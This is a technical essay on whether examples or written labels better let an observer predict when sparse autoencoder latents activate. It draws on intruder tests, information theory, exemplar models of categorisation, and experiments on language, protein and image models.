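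In the sort test, Claude saw the strongest examples of two latents, again without labels, and had to decide which latent a further snippet was more likely to activate. This tests whether a latent's strongest examples are enough to recognise another text that activates it. Lindsey and colleagues also wanted to know whether an observer could tell apart latents with closely related meanings, since autoencoders often contain clusters of them. But their main comparison used randomly chosen pairs, which will rarely be closely related.

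The researchers used the tests to compare sparse autoencoder designs and found that several newer designs did better than the original. But they had chosen which scores to rely on by checking which ones improved as the autoencoder's training loss fell, because they expected a lower loss to mean better features. The chosen scores are therefore not independent evidence that a lower loss makes latents easier to recognise.

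### Latents in a protein model

The intruder task can also be used on data other than ordinary text. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applies it to Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Each snippet is a stretch of 33 residues, the amino acids that make up a protein chain, with marks on the residues that activate the latent.

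The observer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also given each protein's name and some notes on nearby parts of the chain. The researchers tested 141 latents that activate fairly rarely. Claude found the intruder in 34 per cent of trials, against a chance level of 20 per cent, and reached 50 per cent or more on only 17 latents.

Much of Claude's modest success seems to have come from recognising amino acids. A simple rule that compared only the marked amino acids in the five snippets was right 36 per cent of the time, slightly more often than Claude. The rule also did well on 16 of the 17 latents on which Claude did well. Claude was right in only 15 per cent of the 150 trials where the most common marked amino acid was the same in the intruder as in the other snippets.

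Recognising the amino acid is a reasonable way to solve the task, and the prompt told Claude to start there. But many latents depend on more than which amino acid is present. One is active on the amino acid histidine when it is part of a particular three-residue motif in certain enzymes. At the threshold the researchers used, it is active on only 0.3 per cent of the histidines in their data. An observer who thinks it responds to histidine in general can still find the intruder, because the task doesn't test whether the latent is inactive on other histidines.

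Jedryszek and Crook also found that a flaw in the set-up can easily make clear latents look meaningless. When they first allowed Claude only 16 tokens for its answer, it scored 17 per cent on 20 latents that each track one amino acid and should have been easy. With 512 tokens, it scored 97 per cent. The short limit left it no room to reason, and the program that read its answers often couldn't find the required number. Without these easy latents as a check, the researchers might have blamed the autoencoder for the low score.

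### Judging one input alone

Finding an intruder among five snippets is easier than judging a new snippet by itself, because the observer knows that exactly one of the five doesn't belong and only has to pick the one that fits worst. With a single snippet, the observer also has to decide how closely it must fit to count as a match.

For example, an observer who thinks the invented latent responds to any mention of measurement will find the train snippet among the four with units, but will wrongly predict that the latent responds to "the wall is six feet high".

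Judging a single snippet is even harder in ordinary text, where almost every snippet is inactive. Among ten thousand random snippets, perhaps only one or none activates the latent, but an observer who correctly rejects 95 per cent of the inactive ones would still wrongly flag about 500.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini write new text that should activate a latent, rather than judge existing text. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating snippets, with the active tokens marked, and no label. They then ran the new text through the network to check whether it activated the latent. The latent's sensitivity is the share of about ten new texts that activate it.

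In preliminary trials, adding an automatically written label made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues think this happened because some labels were too general.

The main test used an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most latents had high sensitivity. But among 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 in a standard test, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. These latents look easy to understand from their examples and labels, but they are often inactive on text that seems to fit.

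The new texts might have been poor imitations, so the researchers had people compare them with the real examples. The judges, at least one of whom was an author, didn't know which texts were which. They rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that had activated it. A person who predicted activations from this resemblance would have been wrong about most of the failed texts, even after seeing what the examples had in common.

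Sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues had excluded rare latents and those that often stopped activating when a snippet was shortened. This removed about half of the latents they sampled from the smaller autoencoders and nearly four fifths from the largest, so the averages describe the more common and probably simpler latents.

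One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of a general one on some of the cases the general one should cover. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, give the example of a latent for words that start with S, which may be off on "short" and "small" because other latents respond to those words. Someone who sees only activating examples cannot learn about these exceptions. Non-activating examples would help only if they included "short" or "small", and a random sample of them will mostly contain words that start with other letters.

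## Can examples tell an observer less than a label written from them?

A label written from activating examples is unlikely to mention exceptions like "short" and "small" either, because the explainer sees only those examples. Anything the label conveys about the feature was already in them, so an ideal observer would never do worse with the examples than with the label, but real observers can do better with the label.

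### The data processing inequality

Information theory has an exact version of this argument. The mutual information I(a; E) is the average amount by which the examples E reduce uncertainty about the activation a of a new snippet, measured in bits. Suppose a feature is either on or off, and half of the test snippets activate it. The observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about each snippet. If the examples allow the observer to be 90 per cent sure of each answer, and right 90 per cent of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the examples supplied 0.53 bits. (Both observers also see the new snippet, which the notation leaves out.)

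If the explainer writes the label L from E and nothing else, the data processing inequality is

I(a; L) ≤ I(a; E)

The proof is short. Count what E and L together reveal about a, once starting with the examples and once starting with the label:

I(a; E) + I(a; L | E) = I(a; L) + I(a; E | L)

The bar means "for someone who already has". The second term on the left is zero, because someone who has the examples learns nothing more about the feature from a sentence derived from them. Therefore

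I(a; E) = I(a; L) + I(a; E | L)

The last term can't be negative, and it is exactly the information lost in writing the label. For the invented latent and the label "units of measurement", this includes the fact that the latent was off for "kilograms". *Information mechanics* (2026) applies the same inequality to a hidden cause, an observation of it and an encoding of the observation, which correspond here to the feature, the examples and the label.

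The conclusion also holds for accuracy, which is a different measure from bits of information. An ideal observer with the examples could write the label from them and then answer exactly as an observer with only the label would, so its best possible accuracy is at least as high.

The argument rests on three assumptions. First, the examples shown to the observer are the same ones used to write the label. Second, the label depends on the feature only through those examples. The explainer may still choose its wording at random, because a random choice has no connection to the feature. Third, the observer makes the best possible use of what it sees, which requires knowing how features tend to behave and working out everything that follows from the examples.

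### When the explainer has more to work with

The assumption that the explainer and the observer see the same examples is the easiest to break by accident. If the explainer reads more snippets than the observer, the inequality implies only that the label is no more informative than what the explainer read, so the label may be more informative than the observer's few snippets.

A label can also reflect examples that the explainer was never given. Suppose a researcher asks for several candidate labels, scores each on further snippets and keeps the best. The choice of label now depends on those snippets, so an observer given only examples would need them too for a fair comparison.

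An explainer may also have information about the feature that isn't in the snippets. For example, EleutherAI found a latent that activated on function words and punctuation. Its inputs looked random, but it made "her" and "she" more likely to come next. An explainer with that information could write a useful label that no one could work out from the snippets alone.

A label can also help an observer who lacks the explainer's general knowledge. A biochemist who sees a few stretches of protein might recognise an enzyme motif and name it, while an observer with no biochemistry sees only letters. The inequality holds in this case because the theory's ideal observer already knows biochemistry, but the real observer doesn't. Researchers can remove much of this difference in knowledge by using the same model as explainer and observer.

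Even then, the explainer may have more room to reason than the observer. Claude scored badly under Jedryszek and Crook's short answer limit partly because it had no room to reason, although the snippets contained the same information as under the longer limit.

### Information that an observer can use

To describe such cases, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that depends on the observer. They start with a set V of prediction methods available to the observer, such as all the methods that a certain kind of network can carry out. Each method assigns a probability to the true answer, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. H_V(a | E) is the lowest average penalty that any method in V can reach with the examples, and H_V(a) is the lowest without them. The usable information is the difference:

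I_V(E → a) = H_V(a) − H_V(a | E)

This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible method. When V is more limited, processing the data can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the text, so the encrypted and plain versions contain the same information about the message's topic. But a person or an ordinary language program can learn almost nothing about the topic from the encrypted version until someone decrypts it.

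An explainer can play the part of the decryption program. It does some of the work of finding the pattern and passes on the result, so the label can have more usable information than the examples,

I_V(L → a) > I_V(E → a)

even though it has no more information in the ordinary sense.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information and remains true, but usable information is a different quantity that need not obey it.

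In principle, the gap can be as large as possible. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) considers a random string of bits and a scrambled version of it. The scrambling is easy to do and loses no information, but is infeasible to undo. The observer has to say whether a random selection of positions in the original string contains an odd number of ones. Given the original, the observer can just count them. Given the scrambled version, every method that runs in a reasonable time does almost no better than guessing. The proof assumes that such scrambling functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but no one has proved.

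A gap this extreme is unlikely for real features, because snippets of ordinary text aren't encrypted. But smaller gaps are common. For example, Llama 3.1 8b found the intruder far less often than people did.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) take the idea further in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They divide what a limited observer finds in data into structure it can learn and a remainder that looks random to it. Anyone with the seed of a good pseudorandom number generator can easily reproduce its output, but without the seed, no observer with realistic computing time can tell the output from pure noise. The boundary between structure and noise therefore depends on the observer, so a stronger model may find a pattern in a feature's examples that a weaker one misses.

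Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring the input, so usable information can never be negative. Real observers also depart from this theory, because a person or a language model doesn't always know when to ignore something. In Tian and colleagues' preliminary trials, a model did worse with a label and examples than with examples alone, a loss it would have avoided by ignoring the label.

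### Judging by resemblance

Whether examples help an observer depends on how it uses them. Psychologists have studied for decades how people use examples to learn categories. In one influential account, Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model (1986), a person remembers the examples and judges a new item by how closely it resembles them, without forming a rule.

The form of the model in *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* has three steps. Describe the new item x and each example e by their values on several dimensions. The distance between them is a weighted count of their differences:

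d(x, e) = Σₖ wₖ |xₖ − eₖ|

The weights w add up to 1 and represent how much attention the person pays to each dimension. Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance:

s(x, e) = exp(−c · d(x, e))

where c sets how quickly it falls. Finally, with E⁺ for the activating examples and E⁻ for the non-activating ones, the probability of answering "on" is

P(on) = Σ s(x, E⁺) / (Σ s(x, E⁺) + Σ s(x, E⁻))

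where each sum adds up the similarities to every example in the set.

Four snippets from the invented latent for abbreviated units will show how this works. Take three yes-or-no dimensions, coded as 1 or 0:

| Snippet | Latent | Unit of measurement | Abbreviated | About cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ml of milk | on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a rope 12 m long | on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| several kilograms of flour | off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
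| the 8 o'clock train | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the wall is six feet high | to predict | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the observer pays equal attention to all three dimensions and c is 3. Each difference then multiplies the similarity by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The wall snippet differs from the milk snippet in two dimensions, so their similarity is 0.14. It differs from each of the other three snippets in one dimension, so each of those similarities is 0.37. The probability of "on" is (0.14 + 0.37) / (0.14 + 0.37 + 0.37 + 0.37), or about 0.41, so the observer leans slightly towards "off", which is correct.

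With the same examples, the probability of "on" drops to 0.05 if all the attention goes to whether the unit is abbreviated. It rises to 0.66 if all the attention goes to whether there is a unit at all, and the observer will then usually be wrong.

In this model, a label could help by directing the observer's attention. The label "abbreviated units after a numeral" would shift weight to the dimension that matters, while "units of measurement" would shift it to one that doesn't. So a label can improve or worsen predictions without changing the information the observer has.

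The number of examples on each side also matters. Adding back the parcel and speed-limit snippets gives four activating examples and two non-activating ones, and raises the probability of "on" under equal attention from 0.41 to 0.63. The model adds up similarities instead of averaging them, so an observer like this would give more false positives just from seeing more activating snippets.

Some experiments with people support the model well. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky measured how often people confused 16 stimuli with one another and used the results to predict how they would sort them in four categorization tasks. The predictions were accurate, but only if the model allowed attention to shift between dimensions from one task to the next.

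A rival account, the prototype model, compares the new item with an average of each category's examples. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which the prototype model fitted people better early in learning and the exemplar model did later. An observer who has seen four snippets is early in learning, and so may compare new text with an average. This could matter for a polysemantic feature, because the average of an academic citation and a line of Korean text may not resemble either.

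Small language models seem to do something like averaging. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave lists of four words from one category, such as birds or prime numbers, to five models with up to 7 billion parameters. They measured how the first three words changed each model's internal representation of the fourth. They could predict much of this change by averaging the four words' embeddings and applying one fixed transformation, which strengthened some directions and weakened others. The same transformation worked fairly well for categories they hadn't used to fit it.

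These models appear to start with attention weights already set by experience. This works well for familiar categories, but Lepori and colleagues point out that their account cannot produce a truly new concept. An observer that works this way could be poor at recognising an unfamiliar feature, even from clear examples. Word order also affected the models' representations considerably, though it would make no difference to an ideal observer. Larger models that reason in writing before answering may well work differently.

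### Applying a rule

A rule gives a different answer from resemblance when a new item shares a superficial property with the wrong examples. Suppose a red circle and a red square are both called "dax" and a blue square is called "wug". A blue circle resembles the red circle and the blue square equally, so an observer who goes by overall resemblance could choose either name. An observer who has found the simplest rule, that colour determines the name, will choose "wug".

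In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used this test on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained small transformers on artificial data, and these relied entirely on resemblance when the examples were in the prompt. A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule, and one with 1 billion barely did.

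These models are old, and today's are probably better at finding rules, but being larger and newer may not be enough. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in one experiment with artificial languages, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini used rigid or example-based strategies.

A written rule can help a model go beyond the examples it has seen. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) trained language models to recite and follow the rules of addition given in the prompt. After training on numbers of up to five digits, the models could add numbers of up to 12 digits. Those rules were correct, but an explainer has to infer the rule from the examples and may get it wrong.

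### A feature with two contexts

A label can also be accurate but incomplete. Suppose 70 per cent of a feature's activations occur in context A and 30 per cent in context B, and the label mentions only A. These percentages are invented, although labels for real features can omit as much as half of what activates them.

An observer who applies this label perfectly will identify 70 per cent of the activating snippets, so recall is 0.70. If none of the non-activating snippets belong to context A, there are no false positives. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating snippets, is then (0.70 + 1) / 2, or 0.85.

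Now suppose the example-only observer recognises any context it has seen at least once and no other. How much will it miss after t randomly chosen activating examples? This is a case of the missing mass problem, which asks how much of a population belongs to types that a sample doesn't include. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give the expected missing share as

Σ p(1 − p)ᵗ

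where the sum runs over the types and p is each type's share. A type contributes p if none of the t examples belongs to it, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. With one example, the expected missing share is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, so the expected recall is 0.58.

| Activating examples | Expected recall | Balanced accuracy with no false positives | False positive rate at which it ties with the label |
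|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | already behind |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 9 per cent |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 22 per cent |

The 0.92 averages very different outcomes. About three quarters of the time, the four examples include both contexts and the observer misses nothing. In nearly all the remaining cases, all four come from A and the observer does no better than the label.

The label scores 0.06 higher than a single example. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the explainer must have seen more than one snippet. An explainer with a single snippet would write a label for A 70 per cent of the time and one for B otherwise, and its labels would also have an expected recall of 0.58. With 40 snippets, it would almost always identify A as the more common context.

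With four examples, the observer has a clear lead but can lose it through false positives. Its balanced accuracy is (0.92 + 1 − q) / 2, where q is its false positive rate, so it falls below 0.85 once q exceeds 22 percent. An observer who thinks the feature responds to anything vaguely like the examples could easily exceed that rate.

The calculation also favors examples in other ways. It assumes that one snippet is enough to teach an observer a whole context, which is rarely true. It also assumes that the examples are drawn at random from all activations. If context A activates the feature more strongly and the researchers show only the strongest snippets, every example may come from A, and recall would then stay at 0.70 however many examples the observer sees.

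Features that activate in more contexts are even harder to predict from examples. If a feature has ten equally common contexts, an observer with four examples misses an average of 66 per cent of the activations. A label that lists only four of the ten contexts would have higher recall than that observer.

### Reading the example advantage

A positive example advantage may mean that the label left something out. It may also mean that the label was adequate but the label-only observer applied it badly, or that the snippets contain clues unrelated to the feature. Even if the label did leave something out, a better label might include it. In the two-context case, the example advantage would disappear if the explainer wrote "A or B".

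When the advantage is negative, the observer has failed to use information in the examples, provided that the explainer saw the same examples and knew nothing else about the feature. To check this, a researcher could ask the observer to write its own label from the examples before it answers. If it then did as well as with the explainer's label, it was able to find the pattern but hadn't done so when it answered directly from the examples.

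Two observers can differ in how well they understand the feature even when the advantage is zero. In the two-context case, an observer with four examples and a false positive rate of 22 per cent has the same balanced accuracy as the observer with the label. But the observer with examples finds nearly all the activations and wrongly flags many other snippets, while the observer with the label makes no false alarms and misses every activation in context B. Readers can see this difference only if researchers report recall and false positives separately.

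Giving an observer both the examples and the label can help explain any of these results. An ideal observer that already has the examples would gain nothing from a label written from them. If a real observer predicts better once the label is added, the explainer has made some of the information in the examples easier to use. If adding the examples helps an observer that already has the label, the examples contain something it couldn't get from the label alone.

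## Do examples predict activations better than a written label?

A researcher could test this by running the same observer on the same new inputs four times: with no information about the feature, with a label, with the examples the explainer used to write that label, and with both. Nobody appears to have published all four for latents in a language model. The closest comparison comes from vision. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) had a model predict activations from either example images or one sentence written about them. The images did better by about three percentage points on average.

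### What the test has to hold equal

The label should be written from the same examples that the example-only observer sees, because a label can be very good or almost useless depending on which examples the explainer saw. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that responds to food. From its strongest examples, the explainer wrote a label about food and leftovers, which had 89 per cent accuracy in detection. From examples of every strength, it wrote a label about prepositions, articles and words for possession, which had 54 per cent accuracy. If a study compared that second label with an observer who saw the strongest examples, the observer would appear to do much better, but most of the gap would come from the difference in source examples rather than from putting the pattern into words.

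Both methods should also use the same number of examples. This probably won't lower the label's score much. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that label scores from Paulo and colleagues' software stayed flat between 10 and 60 examples. An observer who works directly from examples may need more of them, particularly if the feature is active in several contexts, so a good test would try several different numbers of examples.

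A researcher could instead keep the prompts equally long. Sixteen snippets of 64 tokens take up about a thousand tokens, while a one-sentence label might take 20. With a limit of 20 tokens, the example-only observer would see about a third of one snippet, and with a limit of a thousand, the label could be more than a page long. Equal length is the right choice for someone who has to fit information about many features into one prompt. But to measure how much information is lost when a sentence replaces the examples, the researcher has to give the label writer and the example-only observer the same examples.

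Each human observer also has to work on different features in each condition, because someone who has seen a feature's examples can't forget them before judging the same feature from its label.

### How many inputs the test needs

If an observer is right with probability p on each of n independent items, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 75 per cent accuracy on 600 items, the standard error of one condition's accuracy is 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two such conditions is √2 times larger, or 2.5 points, so an advantage for examples of less than 5 points (two standard errors) could easily be due to chance. Each condition would need about 3,750 items to bring two standard errors down to 2 points.

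Using the same items in both conditions makes the comparison more precise, because some items are easy for both observers and others are hard for both. Suppose each observer is right 75 per cent of the time, and exactly one of them is right on 20 per cent of the items. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.20 / n). With 600 items, two standard errors are 3.7 points, compared with 5 points if each condition used 600 different items.

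But items that test the same feature aren't independent. They all rely on the same label, and if it is wrong, the observer may fail on most of them. The safer method is to calculate one difference for each feature,

D = (accuracy with examples) − (accuracy with label)

and average it over the features. The standard error is then s/√J, where s is the standard deviation of D from feature to feature and J is the number of features.

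De Schamphelaere and colleagues used this method to compare two kinds of label on 453 latents, with 40 snippets for most of them. Their 95 per cent interval was about one point either side of the average difference, which implies that the standard deviation across latents, s, was about 11 points. If the advantage of examples over labels varies by a similar amount, two standard errors would be 3 points with 55 latents and 1 point with about 480, and a language model could test either number with little work.

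Identifying which individual features have a large example advantage takes many more items. Suppose examples and labels work equally well for 1,000 features, each giving 75 per cent accuracy, and each feature is tested on 20 items per condition. Chance alone will give about 20 features an example advantage of 30 percentage points or more. A researcher who looked only at those 20 would probably find a reason why each was hard to describe.

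The remedy is to pick the features using one set of items and measure them on a new set. In the imaginary case, the average advantage of the 20 chosen features would fall to around zero on the new items. For real features, the advantage would usually shrink, and what remained would be a fair estimate of its size. The new items should come from different documents, because otherwise the same accidental clue could appear in both sets.

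### Example images against one sentence

Gu and colleagues used two image encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which turn each small patch of a photograph into a list of numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on these lists, using two collections of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet. For each of the eight combinations of encoder and collection, they excluded latents that were active too often or had more than 20 per cent of their activation on backgrounds, then drew 1,000 of the rest at random.

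They tested each latent on five pairs of new photographs. According to the encoder, the two photographs in a pair were more alike overall than 99 per cent of random pairs, but one activated the latent strongly and the other much less. This made the choice harder than in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, where the two photographs often had nothing in common.

GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, served as both explainer and observer. As explainer, it received photographs that strongly activate a latent, with the most active regions highlighted, and wrote one sentence about what they shared. As observer, it chose the photograph in each test pair that activates the latent more. In one condition it had only the sentence, and in another only the highlighted photographs. A third condition added photographs with low activation.

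| Photographs | Encoder | Label | Activating images | Example advantage | Activating and low-activation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds | DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 3.5 | 73.0 |
| NABirds | SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 1.2 | 67.9 |
| CUB | DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 5.3 | 70.3 |
| CUB | SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 4.0 | 69.7 |
| Cars | DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 73.2 |
| Cars | SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 4.1 | 69.4 |
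| ImageNet | DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 0.6 | 76.9 |
| ImageNet | SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 0.7 | 73.5 |

The images did better in all eight rows. Gu and colleagues give no error bars, but if all 5,000 pairs in a row were independent, two standard errors of the difference would be just under 2 points. Five of the leads are clearly larger than that. The other three, including both for ImageNet, could be due to chance.

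This pattern makes sense if a label loses the most information when the relevant differences between images are subtle. ImageNet contains broad categories such as dogs and buses, so a few words are often enough to identify the right photograph. In a collection of only birds, the latent may depend on the shade of a wing or the density of its spots, which one sentence may not describe precisely enough. The study didn't test this explanation directly.

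Adding low-activation images raised accuracy by another 5 points on average, more than the gain from replacing the sentence with images. However, the labels in the table came from activating images only, so comparing them with the last column isn't fair. Gu and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with 200 latents and 1,000 pairs from NABirds, in which GPT-5.6-Terra wrote a new label from each set of images.

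In this test, accuracy was 62.9 per cent with labels written from activating images and 63.4 per cent with the images themselves. When low-activation images were added to both conditions, accuracy rose to 67.3 per cent with labels and 69.4 per cent with images. The images were ahead by only 0.5 and 2.1 points, and with 1,000 pairs neither difference is distinguishable from chance. An explainer who sees what doesn't activate a feature can evidently convey much of that information in a sentence.

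Images had a clearer lead over the label when the researchers added a third set of pictures. They made these by turning a latent's activation down and up inside the encoder and using a separate program to convert the result back into a picture. For one latent, ordinary photographs suggested pale tail feathers, but the common theme could also have been the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Turning the latent up made the tail whiter. With all three sets, the images reached 72.9 per cent, while the label stayed at 67.1 per cent.

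Gu and colleagues suggest that the gap grows as the evidence becomes richer because one concise sentence can hold only limited information. If so, a longer label might close the gap, but they asked for exactly one sentence and didn't test paragraph-length labels.

The figures from the smaller tests aren't very stable. Activating images with highlighted regions gave the 63.4 per cent accuracy reported above, but 70.6 per cent in another test with 200 latents from the same collection and encoder. The two conditions look the same, yet their results differ by more than any gap between images and labels in the study. In the second test, outlining the active regions instead of colouring them cut accuracy to 67.0 per cent. The way researchers present the examples can therefore matter as much as whether they use examples or a label.

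The study also has no condition in which participants see neither the label nor the example images. Accuracy near 60 per cent looks only slightly better than chance, and some of the 10 extra points might come from a general tendency to pick the more striking photograph. That wouldn't much affect the difference between label and images, but it would mean that both contribute less than the accuracy suggests.

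The fourth condition, with both images and a label, is also missing. In preliminary trials by Tian and colleagues, a model did worse when it was given a label along with the examples. But that model was writing new text, and it might have used the label better if it had only had to judge existing text.

Tests in which an observer predicts activations seem to detect differences that simpler measures of label quality miss. Many vision researchers score a label with CLIP, a program that rates how well a text fits an image. On the same number of latents, Gu and colleagues found an average CLIP score of 0.204 for labels written from activating images and 0.202 for labels that also drew on low-activation images. Yet predictions made from the second kind of label were 4.4 points more accurate.

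### Labels written from different sources

For language models, the most precise recent comparison is between ways of producing a label. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a model to write text that activates a given direction in another model's internal state. They asked whether labels could be based on these texts instead of snippets from a large body of real text.

For each of 512 latents, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote one label from 16 real snippets and another from 16 generated texts. In a third condition, it worked from the output of a natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to describe an internal state in words well enough for another model to reconstruct it. Claude then used each label to judge new snippets. Half of these activated the latent, a quarter came close to activating it, and a quarter left it completely inactive.

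| Basis of the label | Balanced accuracy | Activating snippets recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 16 real snippets | 0.810 | 71 per cent |
| 16 generated texts | 0.680 | 38 per cent |
| Four autoencoder descriptions, treated as examples | 0.668 | 37 per cent |
| Autoencoder description, used directly as the label | 0.533 | 7 per cent |
| Real snippets for a different latent | 0.504 | 7 per cent |

For latents with both kinds of label, labels written from generated texts scored 13.2 points lower than labels written from real snippets (95 per cent interval 12.3 to 14.3). This gap is about four times the average lead of images over sentences in the vision study. A researcher who took the examples from one source and wrote the label from another could easily mistake such a gap for an advantage of examples, or miss a real advantage because of it.

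The generated texts were too similar to one another. They strongly activated most latents, but tended to show only one of the contexts in which a latent is active, so the labels were too narrow. An observer who saw the same 16 texts without a label would probably also have trouble predicting activations in the other contexts.

Used directly as labels, the autoencoder's descriptions were barely better than a label for the wrong latent. When Claude treated a single description as an example and wrote a label from it, balanced accuracy was 0.675. Part of that gain may have come from marks on the tokens that activated the latent, which would have given Claude extra information. But Claude also turned a long, loosely connected description into a statement about a feature that an observer could apply. Some low label scores may therefore reflect wording more than missing information.

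In another experiment, De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared the generated texts with the autoencoder's descriptions. They used steering vectors, directions that shift a model's output towards a concept when researchers add them to its internal state. A judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, saw eight texts and had to choose the right concept from ten. For 334 concepts, it was right 95.8 per cent of the time with generated examples and 92.8 per cent with descriptions. For 119 personality traits and attitudes, the figures were 83.7 and 85.7 per cent. Neither was clearly better, though the examples were about a quarter as long.

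This experiment favored written labels in one respect, because every concept already had a name and the judge only had to match texts to names. The judge also didn't have to predict any activations. Someone might recognise that some texts are about grief but be unable to tell which other sentences about grief activate a particular latent.

The detection experiment would need only one more condition to compare examples with labels. In it, the observer would see the 16 real snippets instead of Claude's sentence about them, and judge the same 40 snippets.

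### Scores that rise and fall together

Paulo and Belrose found that people's intruder scores, which depend on examples, correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores, which depend on a label. Latents that score high on one test therefore tend to score high on the other, but this doesn't show that examples and labels are equally good.

Suppose four latents have intruder scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent, and fuzzing scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent. The correlation is 1, even though each latent's fuzzing score is 20 points higher than its intruder score. The correlation would still be 1 if each fuzzing score were 20 points lower.

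The average scores can't be compared directly because the tasks are different. Someone who guesses finds the intruder 20 per cent of the time, but gets half the answers right in a fuzzing test with equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly marked snippets. A score of 64 per cent is therefore 44 points above chance on the first test and 14 on the second. Comparing examples with labels requires an observer to do the same task with each.

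A high correlation suggests that the latents that are easy to predict from examples also tend to be easy to predict from a written label. A researcher who can run only one of the tests could therefore still use it to rank latents.

### Programs that predict from examples

Before language models were cheap enough to run on thousands of snippets, researchers built simpler programs that predicted activations from examples. The simplest is a token lookup table, which stores a neuron's average activation on each token in a sample of text and predicts that average whenever the token appears again.

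For example, if a neuron's activation on "stop" was 8, 0 and 1 in three places, the table would predict their average, 3, for every later "stop". This works well for a neuron that responds to one word wherever it appears. But the table is wrong nearly every time for EleutherAI's example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", because its predictions don't depend on the preceding words.

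OpenAI used such tables as a baseline in its 2023 work on written labels. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, OpenAI predicted each neuron's activations from GPT-4's usual label, from the table itself, and from a label that GPT-4 wrote using the table's top entries. Scores were generally low and fell for neurons deeper in the network.

Comparing the table with the label written from it is close to the matched comparison, since both start from the same record of tokens and activations. But the table's observer is simple arithmetic, while the label's observer is a language model that can relate the label to tokens it has never seen with that neuron. The table also has more entries than the few GPT-4 used to write the label. Any of these differences could explain a gap in score.

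OpenAI's researchers also used the tables to find interesting neurons by looking for ones the tables predicted badly, since those may depend on context. They found several with less obvious patterns, including some that respond to similes.

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, built a program that takes context into account. It starts with ten snippets that strongly activate a neuron and turns them into a set of patterns in four steps:

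1. Find the most active token in each snippet, and keep only as much of the text before it as the neuron needs to reach half its original activation.
2. Replace each remaining token with a blank, one at a time, to find out which ones matter.
3. Ask a small language model for likely substitutes for the important tokens, and keep those that still produce at least half the activation.
4. Store the results as patterns that end in an active token, with wildcards for positions where any token will do.

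To predict an activation, the program compares the current token with the end of each pattern, then works backwards through the text. One set of patterns matches "except" only when one of several other words comes before it, whereas a lookup table would match every "except".

Foote and colleagues tested the program on ten further snippets for each neuron in a small language model. It predicted activations better than two simpler methods, one of which was a lookup table built from the same ten snippets as the program. The researchers didn't compare it with written labels. The test snippets all came from the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly, so the results don't cover weak activations.

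This program gets more information than the original examples contain, because it runs edited snippets through the network and records how the neuron responds. In the earlier example of the latent for abbreviated units, it could replace "kg" with "kilograms" and record that the activation disappears. An observer who only reads the original snippets can't run that test. If the program had outperformed a label, this extra information might have been the reason.

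A year later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used an improved version of the pattern-matcher on latents. They wanted to measure precision (the share of predicted activations that are real) as well as recall. Measuring precision required so many predictions that GPT-4 would have been too expensive, but the pattern-matcher was affordable.

For each latent, Gao and colleagues used up to 16 activating snippets to build the patterns and another 16 to measure recall. For one latent, precision was 0.97 and recall 0.56, so it was nearly always active when a pattern matched, but the patterns missed almost half of its activations. For another, precision was 0.06 and recall 0.05. This second latent may still have a theme that a person would recognise, because matching strings of tokens can't connect phrases like "a bitter quarrel" and "they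 stopped speaking for years", which share a subject but no words.

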